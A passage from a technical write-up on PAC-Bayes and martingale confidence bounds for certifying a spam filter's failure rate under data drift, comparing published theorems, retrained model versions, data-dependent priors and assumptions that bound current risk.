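This is the Hoeffding-Azuma form, the fixed-$n$ counterpart of the Hoeffding-type bound in the earlier comparison. Its best value in the example is about 2.2%. The best $s$ depends on the KL term, and thus on the posterior, so Theorem 6 uses a list of values set in advance, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and the user can pick the most suitable one after seeing the data.

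Theorems 7 and 8, the Bernstein forms, replace the worst-case variance with the actual one. Let $V_n$ be the sum of the conditional variances of the losses, averaged over $\rho$. For $0<s\le1$, Theorem 7 gives

$$\left|\bar R_n(\rho)-\frac{L_n}{n}\right|\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2/\delta)}{s\,n}+(e-2)\,s\,\frac{V_n}{n}.$$

The provider cannot observe $V_n$, but for losses of 0 or 1 the conditional variance $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$ is at most $\mu_i$, so $V_n\le n\bar R_n(\rho)$. Substituting this and solving for the running average gives

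$$\bar R_n(\rho)\le\frac{L_n/n+\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2/\delta)\right)/(s\,n)}{1-(e-2)s}.$$

With $s=0.55$, the certificate in the example is about 0.43%. This certificate is nearly the same as the one from Theorem 4 but does not require the risk to be constant. Theorem 8 adds a list of values for $s$, as Theorem 6 does.

### Forward and reverse processes

Chugg and colleagues extend these theorems to all sample sizes at once, with the same division. Their versions of Theorems 5 and 7 use forward supermartingales, like the gambler's wealth behind the reference bound, and have no explicit condition on the data. The same is true of most of their other forward bounds, which cover bounded losses, losses with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and losses with a finite second moment.

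Their version of Theorem 4 needs a different tool, because a convex function such as kl can't be written as a product with one factor per step. The proof uses reverse submartingales, which follow the average loss backwards in time. At step $t$, the available information is every future loss and the collection of the first $t$ losses, without their order. The argument works if each of those $t$ losses is equally likely to have come last, which is true of exchangeable data.

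Drift breaks this symmetry. In the earlier drift example, where the risk jumps from 0.1% to 5%, the log contains 20 failures in 10,200 messages after 200 steps at the higher risk. If order carried no information, the latest message would be a failure with probability 20/10,200, or about 0.2%, but the actual probability is 5%. Chugg and colleagues assume independent data from one distribution for the kl bound and for McAllester's square-root bound, which follows from it.

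The conditional risk can change even when the data are exchangeable. When the auditor samples an archive without replacement, for example, the draws are exchangeable, but the risk of the next draw depends on the earlier ones. A reverse bound then limits the archive's fixed failure rate, which may differ from the running average of the conditional risks.

Forward processes do not always tolerate drift, as the betting bound of Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, shows. For each model, a gambler bets on whether the loss will fall above or below the model's risk $R(\theta)$. With a stake of $\lambda$, the gambler's wealth changes in each round by the factor

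$$1+\lambda\left(\ell_i(\theta)-R(\theta)\right).$$

The bound uses the wealth from the best constant $\lambda$ in hindsight, so the user has no tuning parameter to choose. A known betting algorithm always comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{\pi n}$ of that wealth, so choosing $\lambda$ in hindsight adds only about 5.2 to the KL term at $n=10{,}000$. For losses of 0 or 1, the best wealth is the exponential of $n$ times the kl between the observed frequency and the risk, and the certificate in the example is about 0.36%. In simulations with up to 32,768 independent draws, Jang and colleagues obtained consistently tighter intervals than four earlier PAC-Bayes bounds.

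The theorem assumes independent data and a fixed loss function, but its proof needs only a constant conditional risk, which makes every bet fair. If the risk changes, the bets stay fair only if each round has its own centre $\mu_i(\theta)$. The formula then contains $t$ unknown numbers instead of one, so the provider can no longer solve it for a single risk.

| Bound | Condition on the data | Valid for | What it certifies under drift |
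|---|---|---|---|
| Reference bound | None | All sample sizes at once | Running average risk |
| Seldin and colleagues, kl (Theorem 4) | Same conditional risk at every step | One fixed $n$ | Nothing |
| Seldin and colleagues, Hoeffding-Azuma (Theorems 5 and 6) | None | One fixed $n$ | Running average risk at step $n$ |
| Seldin and colleagues, Bernstein (Theorems 7 and 8) | None | One fixed $n$ | Running average risk at step $n$ |
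| Chugg and colleagues, forward, constant weight | None | All sample sizes at once | Running average risk |
| Chugg and colleagues, forward, changing weights | None | All sample sizes at once | Weighted average of the conditional risks |
| Chugg and colleagues, reverse, general convex form | Exchangeable | All sample sizes at once | Nothing, unless the data remain exchangeable |
| Chugg and colleagues, reverse, kl and McAllester forms | Independent, one distribution | All sample sizes at once | Nothing |
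| Jang and colleagues, betting | Independent, one distribution | All sample sizes at once | Nothing |

"Nothing" means the theorem gives no guarantee. The computed number may still be close to a valid bound, as it was for Theorem 4 above.

### Weights that change the target

A bound with no condition on the data can still mislead under drift if its tuning number changes from step to step. For losses in $[0,1]$, one of the forward bounds of Chugg and colleagues is

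$$\sum_{i=1}^t\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\mu_i(\theta)\le\sum_{i=1}^t\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac18\sum_{i=1}^t\lambda_i^2+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta .$$

The user may choose each weight $\lambda_i$ from the history before step $i$. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a bound on

$$\bar R^{\lambda}_t(\rho)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^t\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\mu_i(\theta)}{\sum_{i=1}^t\lambda_i}.$$

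If the risk is constant, it factors out of the sum, and the weights affect only the width of the bound. With a constant $\lambda$, the bound stays at least $\lambda/8$ away from the observed frequency, however long the log becomes. Shrinking weights remove this limit. In one method from *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) use weights proportional to $1/\sqrt i$, and the width of their intervals falls to zero at a rate of about $\log t/\sqrt t$. They assume a constant conditional mean but add that their framework can accommodate drifting means.

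Weights of $1/\sqrt i$ count the first message 100 times as much as the 10,000th, so the weighted average understates a late rise in risk. The table applies these weights to the drift example.

| Bad steps since the jump | Running average risk | Weighted average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2,250 | 1.0% | 0.58% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 1.5% |

The weighted average takes about 5,000 bad steps to reach 1%, more than twice as many as the running average. A certificate for the weighted average can be correct and still lie below the running average, because it bounds a different quantity.

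Weights that depend on the data can make this worse. To narrow a bound, a user might lower the weight whenever the recent losses look more variable. For rare failures the variance is almost equal to the risk, so this rule would give the least weight to the riskiest periods.

Chugg and colleagues say that the weight must stay constant if the mean changes and the user wants to isolate its average. The reference bound uses a single $s$ for the same reason. A weighted average is also a legitimate target if the provider states the weights, and at least one method for certifying language models bounds one.

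### Intersecting successive intervals

The earlier warning against keeping the lowest certificate under drift also applies to two-sided intervals. Keeping the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit gives the intersection of all intervals so far. This intersection is valid if the risk is constant, but under drift it may contain none of the running averages.

The drift example shows how this happens. A lower limit on the running average comes from a gambler who bets on failure instead of success. The derivation is the same as for the reference bound, with $e^{s\ell}$ in place of $e^{-s\ell}$, and gives

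$$\bar R_t(\rho)\ge\frac{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{sL_t-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)-\ln(1/\delta)}{t}\right)-1}{e^{s}-1}.$$

Suppose the provider allows an error of 2.5% on each side, uses $s=1$ and fixes one filter in advance. At step 10,000, with 10 failures, the interval runs from 0.04% to 0.22%. After another 500 steps at a risk of 5%, there are 35 failures in total, and the new interval runs from 0.17% to 0.58%. The new interval contains the running average of 0.33%, but the intersection of the two intervals, which runs from 0.17% to 0.22%, does not.

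The false interval is also the narrowest of the three, so it looks the most precise. The intersection misses the running average from about 240 bad steps onward. After about 670 bad steps, the latest lower limit exceeds the old upper limit, so the intersection is empty.

An empty intersection is some evidence that the risk has changed, because it occurs with probability at most 5% when the risk is constant. But the error begins more than 400 steps before the intersection becomes empty, and during that time it can't be detected from the interval alone. A provider who expects drift should publish only the latest interval, even when it is wider than an earlier one.

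### A tuning number for one sample size

Constant weights keep the target fixed but make the bound loose at most sample sizes. Suppose the provider uses the Hoeffding-type bound with a KL term of 5 and $\delta=0.05$, and chooses $s=0.08$, the best value for 10,000 messages. At 10,000 messages, the bound adds 2.0 percentage points to the observed failure frequency. At a million messages it remains valid but still adds 1.0 point, while a bound with the best $s$ for a million would add only 0.2.

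The repair divides time into epochs whose lengths grow geometrically, a technique that Chugg and colleagues call stitching. The first epoch contains step 1, the next contains steps 2 and 3, then steps 4 to 7, and so on, so that epoch $k$ runs from step $2^k$ to step $2^{k+1}-1$. The provider prepares one bound for each epoch before the data arrive:

- Each bound has its own constant $s_k$, suited to the sample sizes in its epoch.
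- Each has its own error probability, $\delta_k=\delta/(1.645\,(k+1)^2)$. Since the sum of $1/(k+1)^2$ over all epochs is about 1.645, these probabilities add up to $\delta$.
- At step $t$, the provider reports the bound that belongs to the current epoch.

Every bound weights all losses from step 1 equally. At the next epoch, the provider reports a different bound but does not restart the log, so the bounds always apply to the running average risk.

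The smaller error probability adds $\ln(1.645\,(k+1)^2)$ to the KL term. This is about 5.8 at 10,000 messages and 6.5 at a million. The next table shows how many percentage points each version of the Hoeffding-type bound adds to the observed frequency, with $s_k$ chosen to suit the middle of each epoch.

| Observations | Fixed $s=0.08$ | Epochs | Best $s$ for this sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 25 | 20 |
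| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

At the two larger sample sizes, the epoch version is about a third wider than the best bound, but the provider can use it without knowing the final sample size.

These figures assume that the provider guessed the KL term of 5 correctly when choosing the $s_k$. Chugg and colleagues derive a general formula whose tuning does not depend on the KL term, but its width grows in proportion to the KL term instead of its square root. Using a list of $s$ values within each epoch, as in Seldin's Theorem 6, would cover both unknowns but add a further logarithmic increase to the bound. The reference bound needs such a list in any case, because its best $s$ is roughly $\sqrt{2(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/L_t}$, which depends on the number of failures as well as on time.

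Reverse bounds also use epochs, but epochs loosen them more because the divisor is the first step of the epoch instead of the current sample size. At step 1,023, the provider divides by 512, which makes the right-hand side about twice as large. Shorter epochs keep the divisor closer to the sample size but require a larger allowance for error.

### "No free lunch"

Chugg and colleagues warn about badly behaved losses, and most of their forward bounds require more of the loss than a finite conditional expectation. They acknowledge that for losses outside $[0,1]$, such a condition can amount to an assumption about the data, although often a much weaker one than independence.

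Suppose the provider wants to certify the average amount users lose per message. Spammers introduce a fraud that succeeds once in a million messages and costs the victim one million euros. It adds one euro per message to the expected loss, but a log of 10,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing no case of it. No calculation on such a log can rule the fraud out. Wang and Ramdas therefore assume a known upper limit on the variance, and point out that without one no inference about the mean is possible. Under drift, the limit has to hold at every step, including after the spammers change their methods, and the log cannot confirm that it does.

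The provider can avoid the assumption by capping the recorded loss at 1,000 euros and dividing by 1,000, which puts it back in $[0,1]$. The certificate is then valid under any drift, but the new fraud adds only a tenth of a cent per message to the average capped loss.

A simple count of failures can have a similar problem, because the provider's log depends on users to report the filter's mistakes. If new spam is so convincing that half of its victims never notice, the log records only half of the failures, and the certificate correctly bounds the rate of reported mistakes but not the rate of all mistakes. The theorem places no condition on how the messages change, but it applies only to the loss that the provider records.

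## Which model is covered: the latest version or the versions that were deployed

A provider that retrains its filter on users' corrections replaces the model repeatedly. The filter's "failure rate" may then mean either the rate at which the current version would have failed on all past messages, including those that other versions handled, or the rate at which the deployed versions failed at the time. A certificate for one of these rates does not cover the other.

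Suppose the log holds 10,000 messages. Several versions were deployed one after another and together made 10 mistakes on them, a rate of 0.1%. The provider then picks a new version from 148 equally weighted variants, so the KL term is ln 148, or about 5. On the same messages, the new version makes 5 mistakes, a rate of 0.05%.

### Retrospective and incurred risk

Let $\rho_i$ be the distribution from which the provider draws the filter for step $i$. For a single deterministic filter, $\rho_i$ puts all its weight on that filter. The provider fixes $\rho_i$ before message $i$ arrives. Let $\rho$ be the posterior chosen tonight. The retrospective risk of $\rho$ is the running average risk $\bar R_t(\rho)$ from the reference bound, and the incurred risk replaces $\rho$ at each step with the distribution then in service:

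$$\bar R_t(\rho)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\,\mu_i(\theta),\qquad \bar R^{\,\mathrm{inc}}_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho_i}\,\mu_i(\theta).$$

The retrospective risk is counterfactual because it includes steps before the latest version existed. The incurred risk is the average risk that users actually faced.

Chugg and colleagues state that their master theorem also holds for a sequence of posteriors $\rho_t$ that change as data arrive, and they expect this form to be the most useful. A provider could easily conclude that the certificate follows the deployed versions. But at step $t$ the theorem reads

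$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho_t}P_t(\theta)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta),$$

and $P_t(\theta)$ contains the whole record of one model $\theta$ from step 1 onward. Each new posterior therefore re-scores the entire log, and every certificate in the sequence bounds a retrospective risk. The KL term is again the price of choosing after the fact. For the new version, the exponent in the reference bound is $(5+5+3.0)/10{,}000$, which gives a certificate of 0.21%.

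### Testing each version before it learns

The incurred risk needs no KL term. Let $\theta_i$ be the version in service at step $i$, and multiply up the same factors as in the derivation of the reference bound, each with its own version:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{e^{-s\ell_i(\theta_i)}}{1-(1-e^{-s})\,\mu_i(\theta_i)} .$$

The history before step $i$ includes the provider's training runs, so it determines $\theta_i$, and the expected value of each factor is again at most 1. The gambler bets one round on the version in service, then carries the winnings over to its successor. Ville's inequality applies to this single process without a mixture over models or a change of measure. With $L^{\mathrm{inc}}_t$ for the number of logged failures, the result is

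$$\bar R^{\,\mathrm{inc}}_t\le\frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{sL^{\mathrm{inc}}_t+\ln(1/\delta)}{t}\right)}{1-e^{-s}}$$

for all $t$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The 10 logged failures give 0.21%. The figure would be the same if every version were a neural network with billions of weights and the provider had trained it by trial and error.

Statisticians call this scheme progressive validation. Each example is used to test the model before it is used to train it. If the provider instead retrains on Monday's messages and then counts the new version's mistakes on those messages, the count estimates a retrospective risk, and the bound on that risk must include a KL term.

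For independent data from one distribution, *New insights on concentration inequalities for self-normalized martingales* (2018) bounds the average risk of the successive models that an online learner produces. In *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) train a model on ever longer portions of a sample but average only over the last three quarters of the sequence, because early versions have seen little data. For example, if a version trained on $t$ messages fails with probability $10/t$, the versions from step 10 to step 10,000 together make about 70 mistakes on average, and only about 14 of these fall in the last three quarters. Leaving out the early versions makes sense when the goal is a good final model, but a provider who reports the harm to users has to count them.

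Under a fixed distribution, the incurred risk is also the expected risk of a single version drawn at random from the past ones. This need not hold under drift, because a version's risk today may differ from its risk when it was deployed.

### What choosing afterwards costs

The incurred certificate holds only for the sequence of versions that were deployed, whereas the reference bound holds for every posterior at once, including a new one that the provider has not yet deployed. Without the reference bound, the provider would have to test the new version on fresh messages. If that version's risk is 0.05%, certifying a risk of at most 0.21% would take about 3,700 messages.

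Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, separate the cost of hindsight from ordinary luck. Write $\mu_i(\rho)$ and $\ell_i(\rho)$ for the averages of $\mu_i(\theta)$ and $\ell_i(\theta)$ over $\rho$, and let $c_i=\ell_i-\mu_i$ be the amount by which the loss at step $i$ exceeds its expected value. For any distributions $\rho_i$ fixed before their steps,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\mu_i(\rho)-\ell_i(\rho)\right)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\mu_i(\rho_i)-\ell_i(\rho_i)\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(c_i(\rho_i)-c_i(\rho)\right).$$

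The left side measures how much the log overstates the performance of the version chosen tonight. The first sum on the right is the chance error in the scores of models fixed in advance. It is a martingale, and its size does not depend on how many models the provider could have chosen. The last sum is the regret, the online-learning term for how much worse a sequence of choices did than one choice made in hindsight. A standard learning algorithm that reweights models exponentially by their past scores keeps the regret small against any $\rho$ with a small KL term. Lugosi and Neu use this to recover McAllester's classical PAC-Bayes bound.

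The proof only requires that this algorithm exist, so the provider never has to run it. The introductory text *Online Learning* (2019) derives a PAC-Bayes bound the same way. Lugosi and Neu assume independent data, but the identity is plain algebra and also holds under drift.

Even with a score for every candidate on every message, old logs may mislead about a new version that changes how its users behave.

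### A prior for every step

Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, bring the two approaches together. They replace the single prior with a chain $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ in which $\pi_i$ may depend on everything before step $i$, and the single posterior with a sequence $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ that may depend on all the data. For losses in $[0,1]$, a fixed sample size $n$ and a fixed $s>0$, their main theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

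$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho_i}\mu_i(\theta)\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho_i}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi_i)+\ln(1/\delta)}{s}+\frac{s\,n}{2}.$$

The left side of the bound measures each posterior only at its own step. The right side is the sum of the same posteriors' losses on the messages that arrived, a KL term for every step, and allowances for confidence and random variation. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data arise.

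The meaning of the left side depends on the choice of $\rho_i$. If $\rho_i$ is the version in service and $\pi_i=\rho_i$, all KL terms vanish, and the theorem becomes progressive validation with a Hoeffding-type allowance. With the best $s$ for 10,000 messages, this allowance is 2.4 percentage points, so the certificate is about 2.5%, compared with 0.21% from the Catoni-type formula. If $\rho_i$ is instead the version that has just learned from message $i$, the left side is the risk of the updated version on a fresh draw of that same message. Haddouche and Guedj use this as a check on overfitting. It differs from the risk that users faced, because the updated version began serving only with the next message.

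The KL terms add up over the steps, which can make the bound useless. If the KL term is $k$ at each step, the theorem adds at least $k/s+s/2$ to the average loss, and the minimum of this expression over $s$ is $\sqrt{2k}$. Moving a 50–50 mixture of two filters to 57–43 gives a $k$ of about 0.01. A KL term of that size at every step adds at least 14 percentage points, however long the log becomes. At $k=0.5$ the theorem adds at least 100 points, so the bound is vacuous. The sum grows even if the posterior never changes. With a fixed prior and a KL term of 5, the theorem counts the 5 at each of 10,000 steps, while the reference bound counts it once.

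In betting terms, the reference bound needs only one split of the initial coin. In the chain, the gambler pools all the wealth after each round and funds the next round's bets by splitting it again according to the next prior.

Haddouche and Guedj note that their theorem holds for one rule for choosing the posteriors, not for all sequences at once, and they leave the stronger statement as an open challenge. For bounded losses, the gambling argument supplies it. The wealth of the gambler who splits again in each round is

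$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_i}\left[\frac{e^{-s\ell_i(\theta)}}{1-(1-e^{-s})\,\mu_i(\theta)}\right].$$

The history before step $i$ determines $\pi_i$, so $W_t$ is a supermartingale and stays below $1/\delta$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. As before, the change-of-measure inequality holds for every $\rho_i$ at once, and here it applies to each factor separately. Summing over the steps and applying Jensen's inequality gives the reference bound with $\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi_i)$ in place of the single KL term, simultaneously for all $t$ and all sequences of posteriors. With 10 failures in 10,000 steps, this certificate is 1.8% if the KL term is 0.01 at each step and 62% if it is 0.5.

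Haddouche and Guedj also tested learning algorithms derived from their theorem on four public datasets. The algorithms often beat online gradient descent, a standard method, but Haddouche and Guedj had shuffled the data first, so the experiments give no evidence about performance under drift.

### Priors that depend on past data

In the chain, the provider may change the prior at every step without a penalty in the bound, because each prior affects only one round. A retrospective certificate does not allow this, although it needs a good prior more. *Information on trajectories* (2026) compares priors on a deep neural network, holding the data and the classifier fixed. The certificate is vacuous with an uninformed prior and tight with a prior centred on the pretrained weights.

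The guarantee still holds if the prior changes on a schedule set in advance. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) allows a different prior at each step, provided it does not depend on the data. This adds $3\ln(t+1)$ to the KL term, or about 28 at 10,000 steps.

Priors learned from the log are harder to handle. The published paper by Chugg and colleagues includes an extension that lets the user switch to a new prior chosen from past data and keep the wealth accumulated so far. After $k$ switches, the wealth limit rises from $1/\delta$ to $(k+1)(k+2)/\delta$. The preprint *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (Li and Chen, 2026) shows that this extension is false. Its counterexample has 256 models, each starting with a wealth of 1. At step 2, one model picked at random jumps to 255.745 and the other 255 fall to 0.001. Each model's expected wealth is still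 exactly 1, so every game is fair. At step 3, the user switches to a prior that puts all its weight on the model that jumped. The accumulated wealth is now 255.745, but the claimed limit for one switch at $\delta=0.05$ is 120, so the bound fails in every run.

A gambler who had split one coin evenly among the 256 models would still hold exactly one coin. The switch credits the user with a bet on the winning model that nobody placed beforehand. The master theorem is unaffected because its prior is fixed in advance, and the chain is also unaffected.

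Li and Chen repair the extension by dividing the wealth by its value under the new prior at the moment of the switch. Another valid method is to restart, using old data to choose the prior and only new data as evidence. The certificate then covers only the steps since the restart. In both methods, the $k$-th switch also uses a share of $\delta$, which adds $\ln((k+1)(k+2))$ to the numerator of the exponent, about 1.8 for the first switch and 4.9 for the tenth.

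No method is always best. Li and Chen work through three sequences of coin tosses in which the aim is to detect a biased coin, and evidence above 120 counts as detection:

| Heads before the switch, then after it | Fixed prior | Restart | Keep past wealth and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40, then 42 of 60 | 63 | 84 | 139 |
| 24 of 40, then 27 of 90 | 0.85 | 658 | 1.25 |
| 28 of 40, then 28 of 40 | 361 | 16 | 27 |

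The restart performs better when the coin's bias reverses, which resembles drift. These examples were chosen as illustrations and do not show how often each case arises in practice.

*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) carries evidence forward differently. It bounds the new version's risk by a fraction of the previous version's risk plus a bound on the excess over that fraction, and repeats this over $T$ stages, each with a prior learned from earlier data. The number of stages appears in the bound only inside a logarithm. However, the method uses the kl bound, whose proof requires a constant risk.

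### Which figure answers which question

The example gives these answers at $s=1$ and $\delta=0.05$:

| Question | Rate on the log | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What average risk did users face from the versions in service? | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| What average risk would the new version have posed at the same steps? | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| What risk will the new version pose from tomorrow? | none | none |

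The two certificates are equal because the new version's 5 fewer failures offset its KL term of 5. The log therefore doesn't establish that the new version is better, even though its observed failure rate is half the old version's. Each certificate has its own 5% chance of error. A provider who wants both to hold with 95% probability can split $\delta$ between them, which raises each certificate to 0.22%.

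The retrospective certificate loosens quickly as the model becomes more flexible. If the new version were a retrained network with a KL term of 500, its retrospective certificate would be 7.8%, while the incurred certificate would still be 0.21%. An announcement that the filter "fails on at most 0.21% of messages" would then be correct for the versions the provider is about to retire, but there would be no support for it for the version about to be released.

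## Assumptions that turn an average over the past into a bound on present risk

The certificates described so far bound the average risk over past steps. A provider deciding whether to keep the filter running needs a bound on the current risk, or on the risk of the next message. Every such bound requires an assumption about how the risk may change, and the assumptions in the literature differ in how much they loosen the bound and which kinds of drift they exclude.

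### Two streams with the same past

Suppose a formula computes a number $B_t$ from the log of the first $t$ steps and that, for any stream, $B_t$ is at least the risk at step $t+1$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Compare a steady stream of messages, on which the filter's risk is 0 at every step, with a jumping stream, on which the risk is 0 through step $t$ and 1 at step $t+1$.

The two streams have the same distribution up to step $t$, so $B_t$ has the same distribution on both. On the jumping stream the next risk is 1, so the guarantee requires $B_t\ge1$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same must then hold on the steady stream, where the filter is perfect. The argument works for any past the two streams share, including one with failures. At $\delta=0.05$, a valid formula must therefore report 100% with probability at least 95% on every stream. A formula that reports 0% on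 one evening in twenty, picked at random, and 100% on the rest meets this requirement but is useless.

In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) call predicting the next observation "hopeless without further assumptions" because its distribution may be unrelated to those of earlier observations.

This argument does not apply to the running average risk, because one more step can raise it by at most $1/(t+1)$, or 0.01 percentage points after 10,000 steps. It does apply to the current risk $\mu_t$, even though the log already contains the outcome of step $t$. If the filter succeeded at that step, a valid formula must still give a bound of at least 95%. If it gave a smaller value, it would be wrong more than 5% of the time on a stream whose risk at step $t$ lies between that value and 95%, because the filter succeeds at that step more than 5% of the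 time.

### A cap on drift per step

The jumping stream drops out if the provider assumes that risk changes slowly. Let the conditional risk of one fixed filter change by at most $\Delta$ from each step to the next:

$$|\mu_i-\mu_{i-1}|\le\Delta .$$

The risk $k$ steps ago then lies within $k\Delta$ of the current risk. Over a window of the last $w$ steps, $k$ runs from 0 to $w-1$, so the average risk in the window differs from the current risk by at most $(w-1)\Delta/2$, which is less than $w\Delta/2$. This is the window's bias. The sampling error follows from the Hoeffding-Azuma inequality for the $w$ losses in the window. With $L_{t,w}$ for the number of failures among them, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

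$$\mu_t\le\frac{L_{t,w}}{w}+\frac{w\Delta}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2w}} .$$

A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the bias. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best window and the smallest excess over the observed failure rate:

$$w^*=\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{excess}=\frac32\left(\frac{\Delta\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

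For $\Delta=0.00001$, a thousandth of a percentage point per message, and $\delta=0.05$, the best window is about 2,470 messages. The bias is then 1.2 percentage points and the sampling error 2.5, for an excess of 3.7 points. The excess is the same with a log of a million messages, because everything before the window is too old to help. Only slower drift reduces it. The excess scales with the cube root of the cap $\Delta$, so the cap has to shrink by a factor of 1,000 to make the excess ten times smaller.

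Hoeffding-type bounds are again loose for rare failures, so the provider can instead apply the reference bound to the window and add $w\Delta/2$. The next table gives the resulting bounds for $s=1$, $\delta=0.05$, a single filter and an observed failure rate of 0.1% in every window.

| Cap $\Delta$ per step | Best window, Hoeffding | Bound on current risk | Best window, reference bound | Bound on current risk |
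|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 531 | 8.1% | 308 | 3.2% |
| 0.00001 | 2,470 | 3.8% | 974 | 1.1% |
| 0.000001 | 11,400 | 1.8% | 3,080 | 0.47% |
| 0.0000001 | 53,100 | 0.90% | 9,740 | 0.26% |

With $\Delta=0.00001$ and one failure in the last 1,000 messages, the reference bound is 0.63% for the window's average risk and 1.1% for the current risk. If the provider chose the filter after seeing the data, with a KL term of 5, the bound on the current risk rises to 1.9%, because the KL term is now divided by 1,000 messages instead of the number in the whole log. The provider can still use the older messages to choose the prior, as after a restart.

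These figures hold for one step that the provider chooses in advance. To cover every step at once, the provider can again split $\delta$ into shares of $\delta/(t(t+1))$. At step 10,000, this raises $\ln(1/\delta)$ from 3.0 to about 21.4, the best window length to about 2,600 messages, and the bound on current risk from 1.1% to 2.8%.

A cap also means that the risk $k$ steps ahead exceeds the current risk by at most $k\Delta$, so with $\Delta=0.00001$ the bound rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 future messages. Late labels loosen the bound on today's risk at the same rate. If users report mistakes 1,000 messages late, the window ends 1,000 steps ago, and the provider has to add one percentage point to the bound.

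A filter with a risk of 0.1% on weekdays and 0.8% at weekends breaks the cap of 0.00001 by a factor of 700 at midnight on Friday. To cover the jump from 0.1% to 5% in the earlier drift example, the provider would need $\Delta=0.049$, which would make the best window about 9 messages and the Hoeffding excess 63 percentage points. The provider can use a log to refute a proposed cap but not to confirm that it holds at the next step, because the two streams above have the same past changes in risk. The cap has to come from knowledge of what drives the risk, for example a limit on how quickly the sender population can turn over.

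### Letting the data choose the window

The best window depends on $\Delta$, which the provider rarely knows. A method that finds a suitable window from the data would remove the need to guess $\Delta$. In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) study this problem for independent observations whose mean changes over time. They describe an earlier method by Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) as effectively picking the largest recent window over which the mean barely moves, and they obtain similar guarantees without an explicit window.

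Their estimator uses Haar wavelets, which describe a sequence by its overall average and by scaled differences between the averages of neighbouring blocks of length 1, 2, 4 and so on. It shrinks every difference toward zero by a threshold set by the noise, sets those smaller than the threshold to zero, then rebuilds the sequence and reports the last value. The estimate therefore draws on older data when the recent block differs from the older ones only by noise, and follows the recent block when the difference is clearly larger.

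For a record of $n$ observations with noise level $\sigma$, define

$$U(r)=\max\left\{\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r},\ \max_{m\in\{1,2,4,\dots\},\,m\le r}\left|\bar\mu_{m}-\mu_n\right|\right\},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the present mean and $\bar\mu_m$ the average of the last $m$ means. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimator's error is at most $\kappa$ times the smallest value of $U(r)$ over all $r$. The factor is

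$$\kappa=4\sqrt{2\ln(\ln n/\delta)}\,(\log_2 n+1)$$

unless $n$ is very small. Up to this factor, the estimator does as well as someone who knew the drift and chose the window accordingly.

The guarantee is about the quality of an estimate, and a provider can't turn it into a certificate for two reasons. First, $\kappa$ is large, about 185 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Even if the risk never changed, so that $U$ could be as small as $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.005$, the proved error bound would be 92 percentage points. The estimator's actual error is probably far smaller, but a certificate has to use the proved bound. Second, even with a perfect constant, $U(r)$ would still contain the gaps $|\bar\mu_m-\mu_n|$, which depend on the unknown present mean. If the mean jumps at the last step, every window longer than one step has a large gap and the guarantee is weak, but the provider's log looks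 nearly the same as when the guarantee is strong.

Brock and Nagler study the choice of weights for training a model on drifting data. They give each past loss a weight $w_i$, with weights that sum to 1, and measure the noise through the effective sample size $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. Their analysis splits the extra risk of the trained model, compared with the best possible model for the next observation, into two parts:

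- The learning error comes from limited data and from a limited set of candidate models. It shrinks as the effective sample size grows.
- The drift error is the distance between the best model for the weighted past and the best model for the next observation. It depends only on the drift and the weights.

The bound on the learning error holds for all weights in a chosen class at once, so the user may use the data to select them, though the bound loosens as the class becomes more complex. It also holds for dependent data if the dependence fades quickly enough over time. The drift error has no such data-driven bound. Brock and Nagler calculate it for specific patterns, such as a single structural break or smooth drift, and the user would have to know the size of the break or drift.

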